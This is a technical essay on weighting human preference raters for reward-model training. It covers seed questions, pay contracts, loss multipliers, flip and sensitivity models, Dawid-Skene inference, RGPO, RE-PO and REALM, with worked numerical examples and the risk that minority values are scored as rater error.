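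Sometimes the answer key is only the developer's preference. For *Llama 2* (2023), one of Meta's tests required candidates to agree with team members' preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when choosing raters for InstructGPT, tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Such tests select people who will follow the developer's wishes, which may be the goal, but they don't measure accuracy on questions of fact.

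Finally, a rater's accuracy can change. If 5% of the questions are seeds, a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week needs more than six weeks to answer 320 seeds, and by then the early answers may be out of date. Using only the last month's 200 seeds would keep the score more current but make it less precise. Short-term drift may be less of a concern. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studied 46 experienced raters scoring essays for a graduate admissions test, and found that the effect of a check on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring.

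### Checking ordinary work and paying for quality

Instead of planting seeds, a developer can ask an expert to judge a random sample of the pairs that a rater has already finished. The rater can't recognise these in advance, because they were ordinary targets when the rater saw them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examined how well this works. They assume that a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert is then

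(1 + cη)/2

where c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean toward the same answers. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if careful raters are evenly split on every pair.

Close calls are of little use for detecting guesswork, even if the expert is perfect. When c is 0.9, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 86% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 110 checks. For close calls with a c of 0.25, the two rates are 62.5% and 60%, and the same test takes about 4,100 checks.

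Using all the information in the preference probabilities, not just agreement, would reduce these numbers. Even so, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that a reliable check takes 100 to 500 pairs per rater on three of the four datasets they studied. They remark that a company able to pay experts for so many checks could hire the experts to do the rating. They propose instead showing raters some pairs twice to see whether the raters repeat their choices. This requires no answer key but can't detect a rater who is consistently wrong.

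They also compare two ways of paying for quality. A threshold contract adds a fixed bonus if the rater passes enough checks, while a linear contract pays more for each check passed. Under a threshold contract, raters have an incentive to do just enough to be fairly sure of the bonus. As the number of checks n grows, the company's loss compared with being able to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a threshold contract and 1/n with a linear one. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would therefore cut the loss by a factor of about 14 with a threshold contract and 100 with a linear one. These theoretical results assume that raters calculate their effort quite precisely, but the advice to pay for each additional right answer rather than for reaching a pass mark is plausible.

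Telling raters how they did can also improve their work. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five ways to get crowdworkers to draw more accurate boxes around faces in photographs, including bonuses and splitting up the task. Only seed questions with immediate feedback helped. Feedback reveals the answer key, so those questions can't be reused to score the same raters. It also teaches raters the preferences of whoever wrote the key, which is useful when the key is factual but questionable otherwise.

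### Do seed scores predict open-ended judgment?

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues. They asked 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, which of two answers was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were seeds. For half the participants, the seeds looked like any other pair. In this group, those who got both seeds right were correct on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the other half, the seeds contained an instruction to pick a particular answer, and the corresponding figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

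Two realistic seeds separated better raters from worse ones by 11 points and the instructed seeds by seven, but with so few people and pairs, the four-point difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the researchers had chosen the other seven pairs because their answers were also clear. The experiment therefore shows that people who are careful on some easy pairs are careful on others, but not that they judge hard pairs well. Li's tests of AI judges have a similar limit, because the pairs used to set the weights and the pairs used to test them all had known answers.

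Essay scoring is more like open-ended comparison, because raters judge the quality of a text. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 test essays and then 100 more. Raters who did well on the first set tended to do well on the second. A test of ten essays put raters in the same category as the full test 87% of the time.

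The link was weaker in ordinary working conditions. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 1,329 raters of American school students' writing, who had to score at least 70% on a ten-item test before starting. One in twenty of the responses they then marked was a hidden check that experts had already scored. On a scale from 0 to 2, raters' scores differed from the experts' by 0.16 on average. Raters who had scored 20 percentage points higher on the entry test were at most about 0.02 closer to the experts. Experience, education and being a current teacher made no difference. The study included only people who had passed the entry test, which makes the test look less predictive than it is.

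In that study, differences between raters explained 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the students' responses explained 22%. Even 3% can reflect meaningful differences between raters. If raters' accuracies on preference pairs averaged 70%, with about two thirds of raters between 62% and 78%, those differences would also explain only 3% of the variation between right and wrong answers.

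*Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an objective test predicts performance on a subjective task. Participants turned a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen and the pitch of a sound, then used the same wheel to rate how engaging 30 video game clips were from moment to moment. The test predicted who would be reliable on the clips with up to 80% accuracy. But the study had only 20 participants, ten of them trained researchers, and it defined reliability as agreement with the rest of one's group. The test may have measured skill with the wheel, or attentiveness, more than good judgment about engagement.

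None of these studies shows that seed scores predict who will choose the better of two open-ended answers. An experiment could test this by giving raters a varied set of seeds and then 100 realistic pairs of answers in which neither is obviously better. Specialists who don't know the raters' choices or scores would decide which answer in each pair is better, taking as long as they need to check sources and run code. If raters with higher seed scores agreed with the specialists more often, that would be evidence that the scores are predictive.

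Using more seeds per rater also reduces the number of raters the experiment needs. Suppose accuracies vary as in the 3% example, on both the seeds and the realistic pairs, and the true correlation between the two skills is 0.6. With ten seeds per rater, measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.26, and the experiment would need about 120 raters for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 seeds per rater, the observed correlation would be about 0.46, and about 35 raters would be enough.

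A positive correlation would still not prove that the seeds are worth their cost. To test that, the experiment needs a second group with the same budget but no seeds, where the money is spent on extra votes for each pair. The seeds are worth their cost if the weighted votes agree with the specialists more often than the larger unweighted panels do. The researchers should report the result separately for pairs that differ in accuracy and pairs that differ mainly in tone or values, because the specialists' verdict on tone or values may be just another preference.

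## Putting rater weights into reward-model training

When only one rater has judged a pair, weighted voting can't change the outcome, because that rater's choice wins whatever its weight. The developer can still use the rater's record in the training loss, where it affects how strongly the label changes the reward model.

### How many labels each pair has

Several of the largest public datasets have one label per pair. The table combines the figures already given for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with figures from two other sources. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, and AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* is a page on votes between two chatbots.

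| Dataset | Comparisons | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| Anthropic's HH | 169,352 | 1 |
| Arena 140K | 128,287 | 1, since prompts almost never recur |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 4 |

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that most pairs in Reddit TL;DR, an older collection of judgments about summaries, also have only one label. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on only one of MultiPref's four labels per pair to imitate typical data collection.

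Weighting raters may make little difference even in datasets with several labels per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five labels per pair but kept only the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. The public HH data doesn't show which of its 115 raters made each choice, so outsiders can't weight them. PRISM identifies its raters, but half of them judged 19 pairs or fewer.

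### Multiplying the loss

The simplest method multiplies each label's loss by the rater's weight:

loss = w_j × −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here w_j is the weight of rater j. A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the label three times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes such a multiplier, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scales the DPO loss by how strongly reliable raters agree on a pair.

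Suppose that on pairs of a certain kind, raters who made no errors would choose A 80% of the time. A careful rater flips 10% of their labels at random, and a careless rater flips 40%. The careful rater then records A 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the careless rater records it 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If both judge the same number of pairs, a reward model learns the following:

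| Method | Learned rate for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Careful rater weighted 3 to 1 | 0.695 | 0.82 |
| Careful rater only | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Correct flip probabilities | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The log-odds weights from voting, about 5.4 to 1 here, would give 0.71. No positive weights can give more than 0.74, the higher of the two rates, because the result is a weighted average of them. Weighting reduces the careless rater's influence but doesn't undo either rater's errors.

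A multiplier can work better if it varies from label to label. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers flipped labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Models trained by ordinary DPO won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were flipped. A version that estimated a weight for each label won between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. Such weights can reduce the influence of just the flipped labels, whereas one weight per rater also reduces the influence of that rater's good labels. A reward model judged the comparisons, and the artificial flips were simpler than human mistakes.

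Every method in the table correctly ranks A above B. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to get the order right. Order is enough to pick the best of several finished answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can magnify small errors in the scores.

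Under the standard objective, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. If τ is 0.25 and the two answers start out equally likely, the true gap makes A 256 times as likely as B, while the gap learned with equal weights makes it only 12 times as likely. If every pair were equally noisy, a developer could largely offset the smaller learned gap by lowering τ. But if careful raters judged the medical prompts and careless raters judged the legal prompts, no single τ would work for both.

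### Modelling flipped labels

Another method gives each rater a flip probability e_j:

P(rater j chooses A) = (1 − e_j) σ(r_A − r_B) + e_j σ(r_B − r_A)

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, trace this formula to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking items from crowdworkers' comparisons. If the flip probability is known, the true rate is

(observed rate − e_j) / (1 − 2e_j)

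This gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 for the careful rater and (0.56 − 0.4)/0.2 for the careless one, both equal to 0.8.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a similar correction into the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

An alternative called conservative DPO adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the reward model's predictions more cautious but less accurate. With e = 0.1, the careful rater's rate of 0.74 would become 0.69.

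The correction makes the estimate very noisy when raters are careless, although the errors cancel on average. At a flip rate of 40%, it multiplies the ordinary loss by 3 and subtracts twice the reversed loss, so each label has a larger effect than it would uncorrected. With 100 labels from each rater, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 5 percentage points for the careful rater and 25 for the careless one. Averaging the two corrected rates equally gives a standard error of 13 points, which is worse than using the careful rater alone. Fitting the flip formula by maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it gives the careful rater's labels about 20 times as much influence as the careless rater's in this example.

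The correction also depends on an accurate flip rate. If the developer thinks the careless rater flips 45% of labels instead of 40%, the corrected rate is 1.1, which is impossible, and the fitted gap would grow without limit. For the careful rater, an error of up to five points keeps the corrected rate between 0.77 and 0.84. Measuring the careless rater's flip rate to within five points takes about 370 seed questions. Dropping that rater is usually better, even though the estimate stays at 0.74 if the developer doesn't correct the careful rater's labels. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

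### Giving each rater a sensitivity

The third method multiplies the score gap by the rater's sensitivity, β_j:

P(rater j chooses A) = σ(β_j (r_A − r_B))

With a score gap of 1, a rater with β = 2 chooses A with probability 0.88, and a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it with probability 0.62. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the higher-scoring answer.

Sensitivity acts as a weight because it also multiplies the gradient, the amount by which a label pushes the score gap up or down:

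size of push = β_j × (1 − the probability the model gave to the rater's choice)

If both raters choose A, the pushes are 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, which are nearly the same. If both choose B, they are 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 and 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31. The more sensitive rater therefore has much more influence than the other when their choice contradicts the current scores. When the scores are tied, the ratio of the pushes equals the ratio of the sensitivities, four to one.

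A developer can estimate β from seed questions. If the two answers in each seed differ by a score gap of d and the rater is right with probability p, then

β = log(p/(1 − p)) / d

This is the log-odds voting weight divided by the gap, so the difficulty of the seeds matters. A rater with β = 0.5 is right 82% of the time when the gap is 3 but only 56% of the time when it is 0.5.

Using answers that differ more in score can make up for less able raters. In an example by Sun and colleagues, doubling either the raters' sensitivity or the spread of the answers' scores raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

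The predictions depend only on the product of sensitivity (β) and the score gap. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves them unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1. Hosseini and colleagues point out that reversing the signs of all the scores and sensitivities also leaves the predictions unchanged, although the reward model would then score worse answers higher. The developer can fix the sign with seed questions, for which they know which answer should score higher.

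Sensitivity describes the errors of raters who struggle with close calls, while flip probability describes the errors of raters who misclick or don't read. On a very clear pair with a gap of 5, a rater with β = 0.5 is right 92% of the time, but a rater who flips 40% of labels is right at most 60% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes errors concentrated on close pairs as more realistic than uniform flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair.

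The choice matters most when a good rater makes a careless mistake. If a rater with β = 2 clicks the wrong answer on that very clear pair, the label pushes the gap down by almost 2, compared with 0.99 under the standard loss. With a 10% flip probability, the push is only 0.05, because a flip is by far the most likely explanation. A developer who uses sensitivities should therefore also include a small flip probability, even for the best raters.

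### When a rater has different values

All three methods assume that every rater reports on the same underlying scores. *PEBS* (2026) objects that pooled training fits an average rater who may not match any real person.

Suppose instead that neither rater in the earlier example makes errors. One belongs to a group that chooses A 74% of the time, and the other to a group that chooses it 56% of the time. The data would look the same. If each group makes up half of the users, the average rate is 65%, which equal weighting learns correctly. The flip correction would produce 80%, which is neither group's rate. This agrees with the proof cited by Raheja and Pochhi that you can't infer the mix of preferences among raters from choices between two answers.

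A loss multiplier would give one group more influence than the other. With weights of 3 to 1, the group that chooses A more often has three quarters of it. This imbalance is at least easy to see in the weights, which a developer can change.

Low sensitivity implies that a rater chooses almost at random, which misdescribes a rater who has different values and may hold them firmly. If the rater opposes the shared scores often enough, the best-fitting β is negative, and training then counts a vote for B as evidence for A. Hosseini and colleagues intend this for raters who deliberately give wrong answers, and it would also help with someone who misread the instructions and always clicked the worse answer. But when a rater sincerely disagrees about when a model should refuse, a negative β trains the model against that rater's view, as does a flip probability above 50%. It would be safer to keep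 β at or above zero and flip probabilities at or below 50% unless the developer has confirmed that the rater reversed the labels.

Using a single number for each rater can conflate knowledge with values, as with the four raters who all scored 70%. If a rater misses a fifth of the seeds and every miss is about refusals, setting the flip probability to 20% means trusting the rater too little on factual questions and treating a consistent position on refusals as occasional error. Liu and colleagues describe models in which sensitivity varies with the type of prompt, which would separate factual questions from refusals. Even with such a model, the developer must decide whether the reward model should represent an average user, a particular group, each individual or some compromise, and Liu and colleagues stress that this decision comes first.

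### Prompts that only low-scoring raters judged

Rater weights also change how much each topic counts in reward-model training. Raters in PRISM and Arena 140K write their own prompts, and raters in Community Alignment do so after the first turn, so reducing a rater's weight also reduces the weight of the topics that rater asks about.

Suppose 1,000 prompts about bereavement were judged only by raters with a weight of 0.2, while all other raters have a weight of 1. The low weights can't correct mistakes on these prompts, because no better rater judged them. If the reward model could fit these prompts separately, the weights would make no difference to the best fit. In practice, all prompts share model parameters, so the 1,000 labels have roughly the influence of 200, and scores on these prompts depend more on other raters' preferences on other prompts.

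Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe how some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. Suppose the raters who judged these prompts had low weights and preferred religious replies, while everyone else preferred secular replies on other subjects. The reward model could then apply the secular preference to bereavement, and the low-weight ratings would do little to prevent it.

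Flip and sensitivity models can cause the opposite error, in which the reward model exaggerates raters' preferences instead of learning too little from them. Suppose the bereavement raters are careful and choose A 80% of the time, but scored poorly because the seeds covered unfamiliar subjects. With a mistaken flip probability of 20%, the corrected rate is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6, or 100%. With a mistaken β of 0.5, the fitted gap is twice as large as it should be, and the implied rate for a rater with β = 1 is 94%.

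Before training, a developer can compare each subject's share of the total weight with its share of the labels. If the two shares differ a lot, dividing each weight by the average weight for its subject makes them match. Better raters still count for more in subjects judged by raters of different quality. On the bereavement prompts, every weight would return to 1. This preserves the subject's influence but doesn't improve its labels, so the developer should also have some high-scoring raters judge a sample of the same pairs. If they mostly agree with the original raters, the low weights were probably a mistake. If they disagree, the developer still has to find out whether the cause is error or a difference in values.

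## Estimating reliability without known answers

Seed questions are expensive, and many datasets contain none. If several people judge the same pairs, a developer can estimate each person's reliability from the votes alone. A rater who keeps disagreeing with everyone else probably makes more mistakes, if the pairs have right answers and most raters tend to find them.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes that every item has a true but unobserved label, called a latent label, and that every rater has an error table. For a choice between answers A and B, one row of the table gives the probabilities that the rater picks each answer when A is better, and the other row gives them when B is better. The table can therefore capture habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

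If the developer knew the labels, counting would give the tables. If the developer knew the tables, they would give the probable labels. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between two steps:

1. **Infer the labels.** The probability that A is the true label is proportional to the share of pairs on which A is better, multiplied by each rater's probability of voting as they did if A is better. The same calculation for B gives the other probability, and the two must add up to 1.
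2. **Update the tables.** Count how often each rater gave each vote. A pair with a 70% chance of being an "A" pair adds 0.7 to the counts in the A row and 0.3 to those in the B row.

Developers usually start by treating the majority vote as the true label. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

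Suppose three raters judge the same 50 pairs. In every row of the table below, the majority chose A for half the pairs and B for the other half, so one accuracy per rater describes both rows of the error table.

| Votes | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, round 1 | Chance the majority is right, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 26 | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Rater 3 disagrees with the others | 10 | 92% | 92% |
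| Rater 2 disagrees with the others | 10 | 92% | 92% |
| Rater 1 disagrees with the others | 4 | 58% | 48% |

In round 1, rater 1 matches the majority on 46 of 50 pairs, or 92%, and raters 2 and 3 each match it on 40, or 80%. The odds that a vote is right are therefore 11.5 to 1 for rater 1 and 4 to 1 for each of the others. When raters 2 and 3 both oppose rater 1, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4/11.5, or 1.39 to 1, which is a probability of 58%.

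Round 2 recounts the votes with these probabilities. Rater 1 now gets credit for 0.42 of a right answer on each of the four pairs where raters 2 and 3 both disagree with rater 1. Raters 2 and 3 lose credit on those pairs and gain only a little on the pairs where they were outvoted. Their estimated accuracy falls to 76%, while rater 1's stays near 92%. When raters 2 and 3 disagree with rater 1, the odds that they are right are now 0.93 to 1, so rater 1's answer is slightly more likely to be correct. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at about 99% for rater 1 and 72% for the others, and rater 1's lone votes have a 95% chance of being right.

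Rater 1 has this standing because it agrees with each of the other two raters on 36 pairs, while they agree with each other on only 30. This pattern could arise because Rater 1 is nearly perfect and the other two err independently, or because Rater 1 shares one colleague's taste in tone and the other's taste in length. It is impossible to tell from the votes which explanation is right.

The method also needs several labels per pair, which rules out most of the largest public preference datasets.

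### Using the estimates in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies the method to language models as reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). Raters can choose A, B or a tie, so each error table is three by three. A rater's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of giving the correct label. RGPO drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie and trains on the most probable label for each remaining pair.

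It then multiplies each remaining pair's loss by a weight that depends on how strongly the raters agree. Let p be the share of reliability on A's side: the reliabilities of the raters who chose A, divided by those of everyone who chose A or B. The weight is

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = (1 + tanh(agreement))/2

Agreement is 1 when everyone picks the same answer and 0 when the raters' total reliability is evenly split between the two answers. The tanh function compresses these differences, so a unanimous pair counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one. With four equally reliable raters, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair, 0.59 for a three-to-one split and 0.50 for an even split. Differences in reliability change the weight only slightly. In a three-to-one split, the weight is 0.66 if each rater in the majority has a reliability of 0.8 and the dissenter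 0.5, and 0.53 if those reliabilities are reversed. Knowing who is reliable therefore matters mainly for picking the label, which RGPO does before it sets the weight.

The researchers used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, judged by 227 raters, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so they treated every first label in the list as coming from one person, every second label as coming from another, and so on up to six. Scoring habits did differ between positions. But if several people filled the same position, the estimate for that position mixes them together, and gains on HelpSteer2 are weak evidence that telling raters apart helps.

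They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two variants of it. SimPO drops the copy of the starting model that DPO uses for comparison, and IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. The baseline versions weighted all votes equally. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline win rate is before each arrow, and the RGPO win rate is after it.

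| Training method | Llama, MultiPref | Qwen, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

The researchers also reported win rates without the length adjustment, and results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that also uses an AI judge. Including these, RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 came from SimPO and only one from IPO.

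All four declines were small and occurred with Qwen. After training on MultiPref, its Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. After training on HelpSteer2, its unadjusted AlpacaEval score fell by about half a point with each method.

Some of the largest gains only reduced the damage from bad training. Llama's unadjusted win rate was 31.6% before preference training. It fell to 12.3% with SimPO on HelpSteer2 and to 25.6% with RGPO, so RGPO was still worse than no preference training on this measure. Its length-adjusted win rate, however, was ten points higher than before preference training.

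### Better weights or fewer disputed pairs?

RGPO inferred far more ties than the equal-weight vote, at 29% versus 12% on MultiPref and 32% versus 12% on HelpSteer2. Both methods dropped their ties, which left about 7,400 MultiPref pairs for training with RGPO and about 9,200 with the equal-weight vote. RGPO's training time was 19% shorter, which the researchers credit to less noise and better weighting, but RGPO also trained on 19% fewer pairs.

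Much of RGPO's effect could therefore come from filtering out disputed pairs. The researchers tested its parts separately, using Llama and DPO on MultiPref. Plain DPO scored 35.6% on the length-adjusted measure. Adding only the agreement weights gave 35.8%, only the inferred labels 37.5%, and both 38.3%. Most of the gain thus came from the inferred labels. When the researchers used the raw agreement number as a steeper weight, which almost ignores evenly split pairs, the full method scored 35.5%, no better than plain DPO.

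That test doesn't separate the effect of choosing better labels from the effect of dropping more pairs. As a control, the researchers removed the votes that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses, which gave 36.1%. But those were 4% of all votes, while RGPO dropped almost a fifth of the pairs that the baseline kept. A closer control would drop the same number of disputed pairs without using raters' reliability.

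On MultiPref, the reliability scores averaged 0.65, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs, so a low score often meant that there was little evidence about that person. Pulling scores based on few judgments toward the pool average, as with scores on seed questions, would reduce this problem.

Raters who happen to get many ambiguous pairs seem likely to be unfairly penalised, although the paper states that they aren't. When a pair's inferred label is nearly a toss-up between A and B, a vote for either earns only about half credit, so many such pairs lower even a careful rater's score. A 2009 model by Whitehill and colleagues addresses this more directly by giving each item its own difficulty.

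### Checking labels against the model being trained

When a pair has only one label, there are no other raters to compare it with, but the language model's own prediction can take their place. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the flip formula from the previous section, but estimate each rater's flip rate during training instead of measuring it with seeds. The probability that a label is correct is

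w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

where p is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice and η is the rater's current reliability. Training then gives the label a weight of w and the reversed label a weight of 1 − w. The rater's new reliability is the average of w over their labels.

For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model gives each option in the pair a probability of 50%. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 20%, w falls to 0.69, and at 5% it falls to 0.32. At 5%, the reversed label counts about twice as much as the recorded one, so the rater's choice moves the model much less than it would in ordinary training.

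Cao and colleagues tested this on preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. These pairs came without rater identities, so the researchers treated all the labels as one virtual rater's. They also used MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of its 227 raters. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores with DPO were:

| Model and data | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 28.5% | 35.5% |
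| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MultiPref | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The gains were about as large with one virtual rater as with 227 real ones. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to individual labels that the model rates as unlikely, which doesn't require knowing who supplied them. The result also depends on the starting reliability. With Mistral and UltraFeedback, a value of 0.9 produced the 35.5%, while 0.75 and 0.99 both gave about 31%.

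To check the reliability estimates, Cao and colleagues flipped known shares of labels at random and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates followed the true rates closely. The researchers also proved that the method finds each rater's true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences, but this is a strong assumption for a model that still needs training. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

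Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

Here K is the number of options and β is the rater's expertise, which this method learns along with the model. An expertise of 0 means the rater only guesses. The formula is for classification and multiple-choice questions, not preference pairs.

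The tests of REALM on real labels used four datasets of short texts that crowdworkers or trained raters had classified, for example as personal attacks or not. On the three datasets labeled by crowdworkers, REALM was the most accurate method in all 12 comparisons, beating the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. On the personal-attack dataset, with one label per comment, REALM raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. When the model could use every label, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene labels and 84.9% for majority vote.

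The raters in these pools differ more than ordinary raters do, because the researchers chose the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels. On the fourth dataset, where the raters had similar training and quality, REALM made almost no difference. A developer who has already screened out poor raters should expect results closer to these.

The researchers also simulated three raters of varying quality on five question-answering benchmarks. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 set-ups, by an average of five points. It usually estimated good raters' expertise accurately when questions had three or more options, but not when they had two. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, a rater who was right 90% of the time should have had an expertise of about 0.8, since random guesses are right half the time. REALM estimated 0.28, which implies an accuracy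 of only 64%. With that estimate, the log-odds formula would give the rater about a quarter of the correct weight.

Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that a model's prediction is hardest to distinguish from a random guess when there are only two options. Preference pairs are two-option questions, so they have this problem. REALM still ranked the PIQA raters almost correctly, so it could help a developer decide whom to check first, but its estimates are too unreliable to use directly as weights.

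### The need for a reliable majority

With any of these methods, a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether a group of raters is mostly right or mostly wrong. In the Dawid-Skene method, a developer could swap every "A" and "B" among the latent labels, change the error tables to match, and the model would fit the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote favours the solution in which most raters are right.

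Methods that reverse some raters' votes depend heavily on this choice. Hosseini and colleagues learn each rater's sensitivity during training and allow it to be negative, which reverses that rater's votes. In their tests, which used only simulated feedback, the method learned the right scores in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who always leaned toward the worse option, but learned the reverse of those scores in all 200 runs when three of the four raters leaned that way.

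A reliable majority can still lose if the reward model starts with large random scores. If all its scores start at zero, the first training step gives every rater equal influence, so the majority determines the direction of training. Small random scores, about the size a new network normally produces, did little harm, and reliable majorities still prevailed in at least 92% of runs. With large random scores, the three-to-one majority prevailed in only 36% of runs.

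Reversing votes worked well when the method correctly identified which raters were contrary. In a simulated robot task with one contrary rater out of four, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time when that rater's votes were reversed, but almost never when training weighted all raters equally. Once reversed, a consistently contrary rater's votes were often more useful than those of a rater who guessed.

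The simulations in *REALM* also included a case where the majority was usually wrong, with one rater right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. On two-option questions, the two weaker raters did much worse than chance, although Ghiasvand and colleagues describe them as near-random. When all three judged every PIQA question, training on Dawid-Skene labels gave an accuracy of 35%, worse than guessing. REALM reached 65%, probably because it started from a pretrained model that already favored the right answers. Relying on the pretrained model in this way is sensible for questions about physics, but for questions about values it would let the model's existing leanings affect which raters are trusted.

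### A minority can look like careless raters

In all these methods, reliability means agreement with an inferred consensus. Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of answers and nobody makes a mistake. On 70 pairs, they all prefer the same answer. The other 30 concern when a model should refuse a request, and on these seven raters prefer the answer that helps while three prefer the one that refuses. The Dawid-Skene method takes the majority's choices as the true labels, so it estimates an accuracy of 100% for the seven raters and 70% for the other three.

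If the three were instead careless raters who picked the wrong answer on a random 30% of pairs, they would also be 70% accurate. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, even the full error tables of the two groups look the same, and the method gives both groups the same weight.

The scores also depend on who else is in the pool. If seven raters favoured refusal and three didn't, the seven would have the perfect scores, although nobody had changed their mind. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes its latent label as a statistical summary of conflicting votes, not as an objectively correct answer. That is reasonable, but RGPO still scores raters by how well they match the summary. It also gives more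 weight to pairs that most people agree on, such as those about factual questions, than to pairs about advice or creative writing.

In this example, the three raters who favour refusal agree with one another on every pair, while two careless raters would agree on only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). This suggests that the three are not simply careless, but the Dawid-Skene method doesn't use this evidence because it assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. A developer could check separately whether low-scoring raters agree with one another, especially on one topic, more often than they would if their errors were independent.

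### What two-way choices cannot reveal

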